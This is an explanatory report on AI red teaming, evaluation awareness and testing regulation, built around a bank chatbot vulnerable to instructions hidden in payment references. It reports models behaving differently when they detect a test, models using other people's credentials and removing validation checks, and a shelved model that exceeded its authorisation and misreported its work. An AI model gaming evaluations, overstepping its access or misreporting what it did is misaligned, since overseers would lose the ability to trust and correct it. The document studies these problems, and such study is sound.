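A model may behave differently in a test than in use, even if nobody changes the software. One possible reason is evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is in a test. The bank's test would contain plenty of clues if its imaginary customer were called Test User, had no other payments and received 300 one-cent transfers in an afternoon.

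Current models are good at noticing such clues. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts from tests and real use and asked 12 models which were which. Each model's score was how often it ranked a test transcript as more test-like than a real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. The models were asked to make this judgement, so the results don't show whether they would make it unprompted or act on it.

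A common worry is that a red team will find too little because the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) supports this, finding that all four models refused more harmful requests in all six languages tested when given an explicit cue that a prompt was part of a safety test. Anthropic also suppressed one of the internal signals in Claude Opus 4.6 that distinguish tests from conversations. Misbehaviour rose moderately, according to company documentation quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, but stayed below the normal rate of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Awareness of the test therefore doesn't seem to account for all of the newer model's good behaviour.

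OpenAI's latest evidence shows the opposite pattern. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study from 3 November that compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

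The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warnings for part of an attack. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample. Even so, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore still useful for comparing them.

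Other work also suggests that there is no standard way to correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it didn't. But the researchers saw no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, a model first reasoned that the correct answer might be to refuse, then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on what they did, and an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

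The bank's test is more likely to understate the chatbot's vulnerability than to overstate it. If the chatbot suspects a test for hidden instructions, it has a reason to distrust the payment reference that it may not have in ordinary use. Searching its reasoning for the word "test" won't settle whether it suspected one, since Kumari reports Anthropic's view that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe.

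More realistic tests help keep a model from recognising that it is being evaluated. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers at OpenAI replayed real conversations with a new model, which classified them as evaluations about as often as it did conversations in actual use. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents because testers have to simulate the replies of the software the agents operate, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those replies can reveal the test. Newer models may also recognise test settings that earlier ones did not.

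### What the bank can claim

According to Nasr and colleagues, a test of a defence can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken". That result can still be very useful if the bank states what it tried. For example, it could write that two testers with ordinary customer accounts, who knew how the new filter worked, spent two weeks on version 4.2 of the chatbot. They sent 300 payment references based on ten ideas, an engineer read every reply, and the chatbot followed none of the instructions in them. Because this claim specifies the attacker, effort and version, a reader can judge how far it covers the scammer in the bank's threat model.

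A red team's failure to find anything is stronger evidence if the same testers can break something similar. Nasr and colleagues gave participants each task with and without a defence. In one task, people's success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 5.8% to 0.0% when the researchers added a defence called MELON. Because people had sometimes succeeded at the same task without MELON, the 0.0% result was evidence that it made a difference to those attackers. It didn't show that MELON would stop others, and in the wider set of scenarios an automated search beat Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON 89% of the time.

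Many clean results from different kinds of test can support a broader conclusion. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR there was "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. He also said it is very difficult to make results informative about settings researchers haven't tested.

To claim that a payment reference can never redirect the chatbot, the bank needs an argument based on the chatbot's design. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make an agent settle on a plan before it reads untrusted text, because attacks on such agents were guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios. These designs suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. The bank's simpler option is still to let the chatbot see only dates and amounts, which an engineer can confirm by reading the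 code.

A compliance pass can also be conclusive, because the requirement is narrower. If the bank requires that the chatbot disclose no account data in two hundred scripted attempts, two hundred clean transcripts prove that it met the requirement. The scripts needn't be independent or resemble anything a criminal would send. But the pass provides no information about how the chatbot would respond to any other attempt.

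OpenAI uses both kinds of testing on its models. Fixed tests with defined criteria track known problems from one model to the next, while auditor agents with a lot of computing power look for new ones and change their approach as they go. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task and removing validation checks that blocked them. When such a finding reveals a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI confirms it and writes a new test for it.

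## What do laws and certification schemes require?

Most AI laws that require testing apply to the companies that develop the most powerful models. They would not usually cover the bank's chatbot, but they might cover the model its supplier uses. A Chinese national standard sets a numerical pass mark for a model's replies. European and American rules mostly let developers decide what result is acceptable, but require them to follow a procedure, justify the decision or publish something about it.

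### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act expressly requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to do adversarial testing. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build products on it. The Act presumes that such a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to the European Commission, only a small number of providers fall into this group. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains that their duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

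Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The article doesn't specify a number of attacks or a permitted success rate, and it doesn't require external testers.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider can show compliance by meeting a harmonised European standard or by following an approved code of practice. Meeting a standard creates a legal presumption that the provider has fulfilled the duties the standard covers. A provider that relies on neither a standard nor a code must satisfy the Commission that it has used other adequate means.

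Most of the detail comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out what a company that signs the safety chapter has to do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signing is voluntary, and full adherence isn't conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act.

### What testing under the Code involves

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. The assessment must cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The signatory must also look for other systemic risks.

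The evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so a company couldn't comply by running only a fixed set of questions. The Code lists red teaming as an example method, alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous, but doesn't require it by name.

Several terms address problems that can make a clean result misleading. Testers have to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. Where the company's safety case depends on safeguards, testers must test them under adversarial pressure. They must also reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate in the test setting, which a company might support by using large enough samples and keeping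 test questions out of the training data. External validity means the result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test, which a company could support by documenting how the test environment differs from real use.

The Code is unusually specific about the testers' working conditions. Teams need technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question, which a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field would indicate. They must have adequate computing power and staff and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues give 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This includes designing, debugging and analysing the tests as well as running them, so an evaluator with a finished test might need less. Even so, the four days SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra model look very short.

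Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need them if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It also doesn't need them if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

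Each company defines what level of risk is acceptable. For each of the four named risks, it sets measurable tiers based at least partly on what the model can do, and at least one tier must lie above the model's current level. It must also justify the tiers and add a safety margin. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. This is a real condition for release, but two companies could obtain the same test result and reach opposite decisions while both complying with the Code.

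### What the regulator sees

The company sends its reasoning and results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally by the time the model goes on sale. Its report must explain how it ran and scored the evaluations, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company must generally update the report every six months for its most capable models, and it must keep the underlying documentation for at least ten years.

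Five samples show the AI Office what a test looked like, but they tell it little about how accurately the judge scored the replies. If the judge had scored 10% of the replies wrongly, five random samples would contain no mistake about 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The safety chapter also applies only to models, not to the products built on them. Samwald and colleagues do want evaluators to consider the surrounding software they can reasonably foresee, and to test a model with the tools it will have in use. But the supplier of the bank's model couldn't be expected to know how this bank set up its chatbot, so it could follow the Code carefully and never find the payment-reference flaw.

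### High-risk systems and their new dates

A separate part of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which are defined mainly by their purpose. The customer-service chatbot wouldn't normally qualify, but a system that decides whether the bank's customers are creditworthy would.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance and suited to its purpose. This is much closer to a compliance test than anything in Article 55, although the Act does not set the thresholds itself. For many of the listed uses, including credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment. Some biometric systems and regulated products must be assessed by an outside body. Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years.

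These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under other EU safety laws. Many guides still give the earlier starting date of August 2026, which an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus changed in July 2026. The delay didn't affect Article 55. Financial regulation may separately require a European bank to commission threat-led penetration tests of its live systems.

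### China's pass marks

China's GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025) is the clearest example of testing against a pass mark. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and applies to providers of generative AI services to the public, especially services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people.

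The catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) classes it as a recommended standard, so it isn't itself a law, but it supports the filing and registration of AI services. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which analysed an earlier draft, described the requirements as practical support for China's 2023 Interim Measures, the regulations that directly govern such services.

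The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern what it calls socialist core values, including pornography and incitement to subvert the state, and nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial violations, infringements of other people's rights, and replies too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical information. The provider writes test questions for all 31, draws a random sample and scores the model's replies.

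| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies contain none of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for people to check and 1,000 for software | At least 90% acceptable |
| Model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Because of the last test, a model can't pass by refusing everything. The questions it should answer must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health.

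Only the 90% figure appears in the main requirements. The question-bank sizes, the samples and the two refusal thresholds come from an appendix marked "for reference". The same appendix says that people check training data by inspecting at least 4,000 items of each kind, such as text or images, and that at least 96% must be acceptable. Each group of checks is rated compliant if all its compulsory items come out as expected and non-compliant otherwise.

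Providers can run these tests themselves, and the standard also serves as a reference for regulators and third-party evaluators. Assessors look at the model's replies and at documents, including monitoring logs and evidence that the provider retested the model after important updates. The provider should refresh its question banks at least once a month.

### What 90% establishes

A sample of 1,000 is large enough to distinguish a good model from a bad one, but it can't reliably distinguish between models close to the 90% pass mark. Suppose that 89% of a model's replies to questions of this kind would be acceptable. If the sampled questions are representative and independent, the model would still reach 90% in about one sample in six. A model at 91% would fall below 90% in about one sample in eight.

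The average also doesn't show where the failures are. The question bank needs at least 50 questions for each type of risk under core values and discrimination, but only 20 for each other type, including infringement of people's rights over their personal information. If a question bank of 2,000 had the minimum 20 on that subject, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. A model could get all ten wrong and lose only one percentage point. It could therefore pass comfortably even if a chatbot built on it leaked personal information whenever somebody asked, which would be a disaster for a company like our bank.

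There is also a risk that a model passes because it was trained on the test questions. One safety measure the standard suggests is to optimise the model on a bank of risky questions and then test it again. The standard does not require a provider to keep those questions separate from the ones that determine whether the model passes. Under the European Code, by contrast, keeping test data out of training is one way to demonstrate internal validity.

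The pass mark applies to the model's output before any other software processes it, so a provider can't hide a poor model behind a filter. For the same reason, the score doesn't show how well the filter works, or what happens when the model can open a dispute over a card payment. The questions come from a prepared bank, so the test needn't include adaptive attacks.

The standard is still useful despite these limits on what a pass proves, because a provider knows in advance what it has to achieve and a regulator can repeat the test. It's less clear how strictly anyone enforces the standard. The introduction to the English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, raises that doubt about the more stringent measures, given the fierce competition and rapid releases in China's AI industry.

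### American states and the audit of a promise

American state laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These are developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish their safety protocols, and also gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state. DLA Piper (2026) sees an emerging national standard of transparency in these state laws, although Congress hasn't enacted one.

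Illinois went further with SB 315, now *Public Act 104-0538*. It requires developers to have a framework covering, among other things, how they protect unreleased models from theft and how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents human oversight. Developers must review the framework at least once a year. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and results, and state how far third-party evaluators were involved.

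A developer must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) noted in July that neither California nor New York had such a requirement. The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of what it publishes, according to Wilson Sonsini. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report.

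Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations in general and of the developer's internal controls. DLA Piper, Wilson Sonsini and Morrison Foerster describe an audit of the framework requirements. This narrower reading seems more likely, since DLA Piper quotes the clause and ties it to a single section of the law. On that reading, the auditor wouldn't have to check, for example, whether the developer reported incidents on time.

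On either reading, this is a compliance audit, and the auditor doesn't have to attack a model. If a developer's framework promises two weeks of red teaming before each release, the auditor can ask for evidence that this was done. It is harder to tell from a compliance check whether two weeks was enough, although the auditor's report may include recommendations.

California has since enacted two bills on outside assessment. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. The original AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Legislators amended both bills, so these early texts are a better guide to the bills' purpose than to present duties.

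### The White House Accord

At the federal level, the United States relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

The companies promised four layers of control. They will monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure the models don't hack into systems. An internal team will check that these controls work. An external auditor or evaluator will independently check whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI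 Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The company therefore has much control over what the outsider assesses. A monitoring system meant to catch only crude attacks could work as intended and miss everything else. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might fill part of that gap. The Accord also says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

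Another federal scheme tests models more directly. Newsday (2026) reported that an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government vetting of the most advanced systems for national security risks, for up to a month before release. But the framework behind the order was still confidential in September, so outsiders couldn't tell what the government tested or what happened to a model that did badly. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged the president to release the framework in a letter dated 9 September.

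### Voluntary standards and a private certificate

NIST's Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, suggests about 200 actions for managing twelve kinds of risk. Any organisation can use it. It recommends red teaming by experts, members of the public or people working with AI tools, and further analysis of the results before an organisation bases decisions on them. It sets no pass mark and does not require organisations to report to NIST, though a contract or law could make parts of it binding.

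ETSI EN 304 223 is narrower and firmer. The standard, from the European standards organisation ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems under 13 principles. Developers that adopt it must security-test a model or system before release, and the organisation that operates the system must test it again before deployment, with the developer's support. The standard recommends independent testers with relevant skills but doesn't require them. It fits the bank's position better than Article 55 does, because the bank would have to test the chatbot with its own account data and payment references connected. But it doesn't set a maximum rate of successful attacks.

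AIUC-1 is a private certification for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that links its certificates to insurance. Its requirements cover security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and effects on society. An accredited auditor checks the company's controls, and testers try to make the agent fail, for example by hijacking it or getting it to misuse its tools. To pass, a company must meet the mandatory requirements that apply to its product. The certificate lasts a year, with technical tests at least every quarter.

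Repeated testing is the most useful feature of AIUC-1. If the bank's supplier replaced the model the day after a test, the new version could run for about three months before anyone tested it for the certificate, compared with up to a year under annual testing. The scheme's commercial purpose creates conflicting incentives. An insurer loses money if a certified agent causes expensive accidents, but a company that sells certificates also wants customers to be able to get them.

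### Result, process or disclosure

The regimes differ most in what a company would have to do to break the rules.

| Regime | Main requirement | Who sets the standard of success? |
|---|---|---|
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Result | The standard's authors |
| EU high-risk rules | Result and process | The provider, within the Act's requirements |
| EU Article 55 and Code of Practice | Process, with a report to the AI Office | The developer, subject to review by the Commission |
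| ETSI EN 304 223 | Process | The organisation that adopts it |
| NIST Generative AI Profile | Process, as advice | The organisation that uses it |
| AIUC-1 | Process, with recurrent tests | The certification scheme |
| White House Accord | Process, as a promise | The company |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure, with an audit from 2028 | The developer, in its framework |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure | The developer |

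A company fails a result requirement if its model scores 89% when the pass mark is 90%, however carefully it tested. It breaches a process requirement if it skips a required test, even if the model turns out to be harmless. Under a disclosure requirement, it can find a serious weakness, describe it accurately and still comply.

Most of the regimes combine more than one kind of requirement. The Chinese standard requires many records as well as a score, and a signatory to the European Code may not release a model whose risks it has judged unacceptable. Disclosure rules can also create a duty to follow a process. California requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that does a week of red teaming breaks the law if it promised a month, but not if it promised a week.

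## Does red teaming serve safety or compliance?

Critics suspect that much red teaming exists to show regulators and customers that a company has tested its product, whatever the tests found. They call it security theatre, meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer.

### From a vague word to a launch

Feffer and colleagues ask in the title of their survey whether red teaming is a silver bullet or security theatre. Their argument, with a few gaps filled in, goes like this. Someone worries that a model will insult people, leak personal data or help build a weapon, and the developer answers that it has red-teamed the model. Because the term has no agreed meaning, the developer can give the same answer to every worry, even if the exercise examined only one. Nobody said beforehand what result would count as a failure, so the developer can present any result as good news.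 It can cite a long list of harmful replies as evidence that the team was thorough, or a short list as evidence that the model is safe, and it puts the model on sale on the planned date either way.

None of the six public exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined stopped a release. They suggest this may be because an internal team has conflicting interests and may never recommend blocking a launch, while outsiders who might recommend it often have no power to make it happen. They fear that red teaming could become little more than an "approval-stamping process", in which a company says it did the exercise but gives no details of what it found or fixed.

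This is the weakest step in the argument. If the bank's red team finds the payment-reference flaw in March and engineers repair it in April, the chatbot can launch on time in May and the exercise has still prevented thefts. A better complaint is that developers said so little about their repairs that outsiders couldn't tell whether they had made any. Feffer and colleagues also allow that companies may test effectively in private, and say only that offering red teaming as a cure for every risk "verges on" theatre.

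*When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater* is by someone who built automated tests at Giskard, marketed them as red teaming, and admits to having helped create the confusion over the term. The essay says that testers commonly run a set of hostile prompts, collect the replies and produce a nice report. It compares this to running a vulnerability scanner, a program that checks computers for known holes, and recommends it to everybody as a cheap first step. The problem comes when calling this red teaming hides the fact that nobody has done the harder work of imagining how a particular system could fail its users in ways that no checklist includes. Someone who spent weeks attacking the bank's chatbot and someone who ran a list of prompts from the internet can both say that they red-teamed it, so the bank has to ask what they did.

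### What companies and campaigners told NIST

In December 2023, NIST asked the public how it should carry out its duties under President Biden's executive order, including the duty to write red-teaming guidelines. Feffer and colleagues analysed the replies, which ranged from a few angry lines about companies training on stolen art to long technical reports. Individuals and civil society groups sent the most comments, but companies also sent many. Small companies often used theirs to advertise products that could help NIST.

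Many companies and campaign groups complained that the order defined red teaming vaguely. Google wrote that people often use the term as a "catch-all" for AI safety testing, which it considered confusing and potentially counter-productive. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, asked for global standards, and Meta asked for examples of good practice. OpenAI and Mozilla were among those who wanted NIST to separate tests of a model from tests of the system around it. These requests count against the simplest version of the charge that red teaming is theatre, because a company that benefits from a vague term has little reason to ask for a precise one, although it may hope for a definition that it already meets.

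Companies and civil society groups disagreed about when to involve outside testers. Google wanted "flexible" guidelines that would require or recommend external red teaming only where it was necessary and technologically feasible, but didn't explain how to judge feasibility. Intel preferred to start with technical experts and professional red-teamers, then bring in subject experts as needed to control costs. Civil society groups often urged NIST to involve outsiders from the beginning.

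Google also argued that companies need not publish many of the weaknesses they find, unless users have to act on them or an attacker has already exploited them and affected users. It based this on practice in computer security, where publishing an unrepaired flaw can help criminals. But under this rule a developer could red-team its model, find a serious weakness, choose not to fix it and tell nobody outside the company.

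Feffer and colleagues conclude from the comments and their other evidence that public talk of red teaming does more to calm regulators than to offer a concrete solution. The comments alone show only that the term was vague and that some large companies wanted control over access and disclosure. Those companies may have wanted to look safe, or they may have had ordinary concerns about cost and secrecy. The contrast between industry and civil society is also less clear-cut than it seems, because the paper includes the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, among its examples of government agencies.

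### A reassuring public act

Spelda and Stritecky (2025) make a political argument that goes further in *Security practices in AI development*. They borrow from research on how governments deal with migration and terrorism, including the political scientist Didier Bigo's work on risk-management routines that put the people who perform them in a position to make claims about security. Spelda and Stritecky think AI companies use red teaming in this way.

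Spelda and Stritecky begin with the limits of red teaming. Developers train a model towards answers that people prefer, red-team it, and train it again on the prompts that got through. However often they repeat this, they can't test every possible input. Spelda and Stritecky compare the problem to testing ordinary software, where the number of possible routes through a program grows exponentially with the number of decisions it makes. A program that makes thirty yes-or-no decisions in a row can have more than a billion routes, and a language model accepts almost any text. The test results therefore support a prediction about untried inputs, but can't guarantee anything about them.

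Policymakers still want guarantees. According to Spelda and Stritecky, companies respond with public statements that tacitly admit that current methods are weak, announce research to improve them, and point to the work already under way. Spelda and Stritecky see the 2023 executive order as a product of this process. In their view, it accepted training and red teaming as sufficient for AI safety, so a way of developing a commercial product came to count as a way of making it safe.

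This helps explain how an unfinished method became respectable so quickly. It doesn't show that anyone was reassured, because Spelda and Stritecky rely on published research and company announcements and collected no new data from the officials involved. The order also told NIST to write red-teaming guidelines, which suggests that the White House did not yet consider the method sufficient. An exercise can also be useful while reassuring people, as when a fire drill reveals that the back door sticks.

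### Twenty-two interviews

If regulation shapes what red teams look for, we might expect the people who write the attacks to mention it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations meant to provoke harmful replies. The researchers found candidates mainly through two websites for sharing datasets and code, ranked them by how widely others used their work, and invited 76. Each interview lasted between 40 minutes and an hour, and two of the researchers coded the transcripts by theme.

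The interview study claims that current red teaming tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, fit regulatory compliance or have caused a public controversy. This claim comes from the study's discussion of earlier literature, and the interviews weren't designed to test it. The interviews also couldn't have revealed much about company motives, because 15 of the 22 participants were doctoral students and only three worked in industry.

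The interviews are better evidence of how tests become narrow without pressure from a regulator. One participant chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which allowed a fair comparison. Another focused on illegal suggestions because he thought them "most important and most straightforward". Nineteen of the 22 participants worked on single messages rather than conversations. None had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science, though one pointed out that only a professional can judge whether instructions for making poison gas are accurate.

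Alvarado Garcia and colleagues connect these choices to a preference for technical novelty, such as a new way to break a model, over the settings where people might get hurt. A company that dropped compliance testing and hired researchers with this preference could still end up with a narrow exercise. Critics who blame compliance for every gap in coverage therefore overstate its role.

### How compliance can distort a test

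Compliance can nevertheless make a narrow test worse. Suppose the bank's supplier learns that next year's test will use the same 200 scripted attempts to extract account data, and trains the model on all of them. The chatbot then refuses all 200. Dividing three by 200 would suggest an upper bound of 1.5% per attempt, but that bound doesn't apply to attacks the model wasn't trained on, and the chatbot might still fail on one in ten of those.

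Developers commonly retrain the model on the prompts that red-teamers found, so a successful attack that later becomes an item in a fixed test may already have been used for training, even if nobody meant to cheat. Passing that item shows that the model learned the answer, but it is much weaker evidence that the model learned to resist the technique behind the attack.

Choosing an easy scope has a similar effect and doesn't require changing the model. If the bank's test covers only "messages that customers type into the chat window", it excludes payment references, and with them the worst flaw anyone has found in the model's behaviour. The wording sounds natural, and a busy compliance officer might choose it with no bad intent.

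Reusing someone else's list can hide such a choice. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that people who reused datasets adopted the datasets' definitions of harm and rarely challenged them. One participant complained that BeaverTails, a popular dataset, contained more than a hundred harmful actions but that most of its sentences reworded the same ones. A supplier could run thousands of such prompts and quote the total in its sales material, but have tested for very few kinds of failure.

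Lawyers worry that red-team records could be used against a company in court. A panel discussed the issue at RSAC's 2026 conference, a major computer-security industry event. TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law* (2026) reports a warning from Kip Boyle, the founder of a risk consultancy, that a company might have to hand over such records in a lawsuit. He was particularly concerned about findings that a company chooses not to fix, because one of them could become damning evidence against it.

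Legal privilege, which can keep communications between lawyers and their clients confidential, offers only limited protection. Boyle said copying lawyers into emails wasn't enough. David Patariu, an attorney, said a company that claims privilege only after its engineers have run the tests will seem to be hiding the documents. He advised companies to seek legal advice before testing begins.

This is sensible advice for a company, but it could discourage a tester from clearly recording that the bank's chatbot follows instructions in payment references. If she writes this down and the bank leaves the flaw open for 71 days, she has created evidence against her employer. She might instead mention it to an engineer in person, or describe it in the report as an area for improvement. Next year's team would then not know about the flaw. We don't know how often this happens, because the panel gave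 warnings rather than figures and unrecorded findings are hard to count.

### The case for compliance

The same panel also made a good case for testing with regulators and courts in mind. Scott Giordano, a law firm partner, said that red teaming is "rapidly becoming a legal standard". Joey Melo, a red-team specialist at the security company CrowdStrike, predicted that regulators and insurers would increasingly require adversarial testing. Lawyers and security testers have a commercial interest in saying so, but a requirement can still help a red team.

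Money is an obvious reason to start testing. A bank can postpone a month of open-ended testing that has no deadline and may find nothing, but delay becomes expensive if an insurer wants the results by 1 June. A law can also be a reason to start. A doctoral student in Spain, interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, worked on checking models against the EU AI Act. He also ran sessions in Spanish and Basque, whereas most red-teaming datasets rely on English.

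A fixed test also catches the worst products. A chatbot that discloses account data in twenty of two hundred scripted attempts shouldn't have access to the database. Without a minimum testing requirement, a careless supplier might not run even those scripts.

The panel's lawyers didn't recommend silence, either. Patariu expected regulators and company boards to ask for documentation of what a company did, and thought a company that couldn't prove it had tested would appear to have inadequate security. A documented programme can help show that a company took reasonable precautions. Fear of a lawsuit can therefore encourage a company to keep better records in general, even if it discourages a tester from recording a particular embarrassing flaw.

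It can also force repairs. According to TechTarget, Patariu's next question was how the company had dealt with the results. Once a flaw is documented, a manager who leaves it unfixed may later have to explain why. Voluntary arrangements have often been less effective. Feffer and colleagues found that most of the weaknesses academics reported to AI developers persisted. In one rare exception, OpenAI made ChatGPT more resistant to an attack that revealed its training data and changed its terms of use to forbid the attack. It did so only after the researchers published their paper, 90 days after first telling the company.

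The bank's rule that engineers must fix serious findings within thirty days is also a compliance requirement. Without it, the auditor would have had no standard for judging 71 days too long. But the rule could work only because a red team with a loose brief had found a problem to log.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Internal testing led OpenAI to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September. According to the Otago Daily Times article *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had improved in some respects, such as laziness, but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users about the work it had done.

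CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* gives more detail from The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story. The model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, or tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and sometimes did not accurately report what it had or hadn't done. The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

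The decision shows that developers' safety tests are not always for show. Jain described the standard as OpenAI's own, and a company that wanted only a favourable report could have lowered it.

The cancelled release is weaker evidence for red teaming in particular. The press described alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent, and The Free Press Journal reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. Fixed tests are well suited to comparing two versions on the same measure. The cancellation may therefore be better evidence for fixed tests whose results have consequences than for open-ended attacks.

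OpenAI's motives are also hard to separate, because the same decision could protect the public, the company's reputation and its sales. Its models had broken into Hugging Face in July, another of its models had accessed a database belonging to Australia's health system, and the company had just announced a pause in some of its training. Another incident could have seriously harmed the company. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product, regardless of safety.

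On 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a model for complex professional work whose slides and spreadsheets follow the user's directions more closely. Customers who knew about the cancellation would also want to know how Astra did on the two evaluations that had gone badly for GPT-6.1. The Wall Street Journal's report didn't name those evaluations, so it is difficult for outsiders to check whether Astra does better on them.

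### New York's hiring audits

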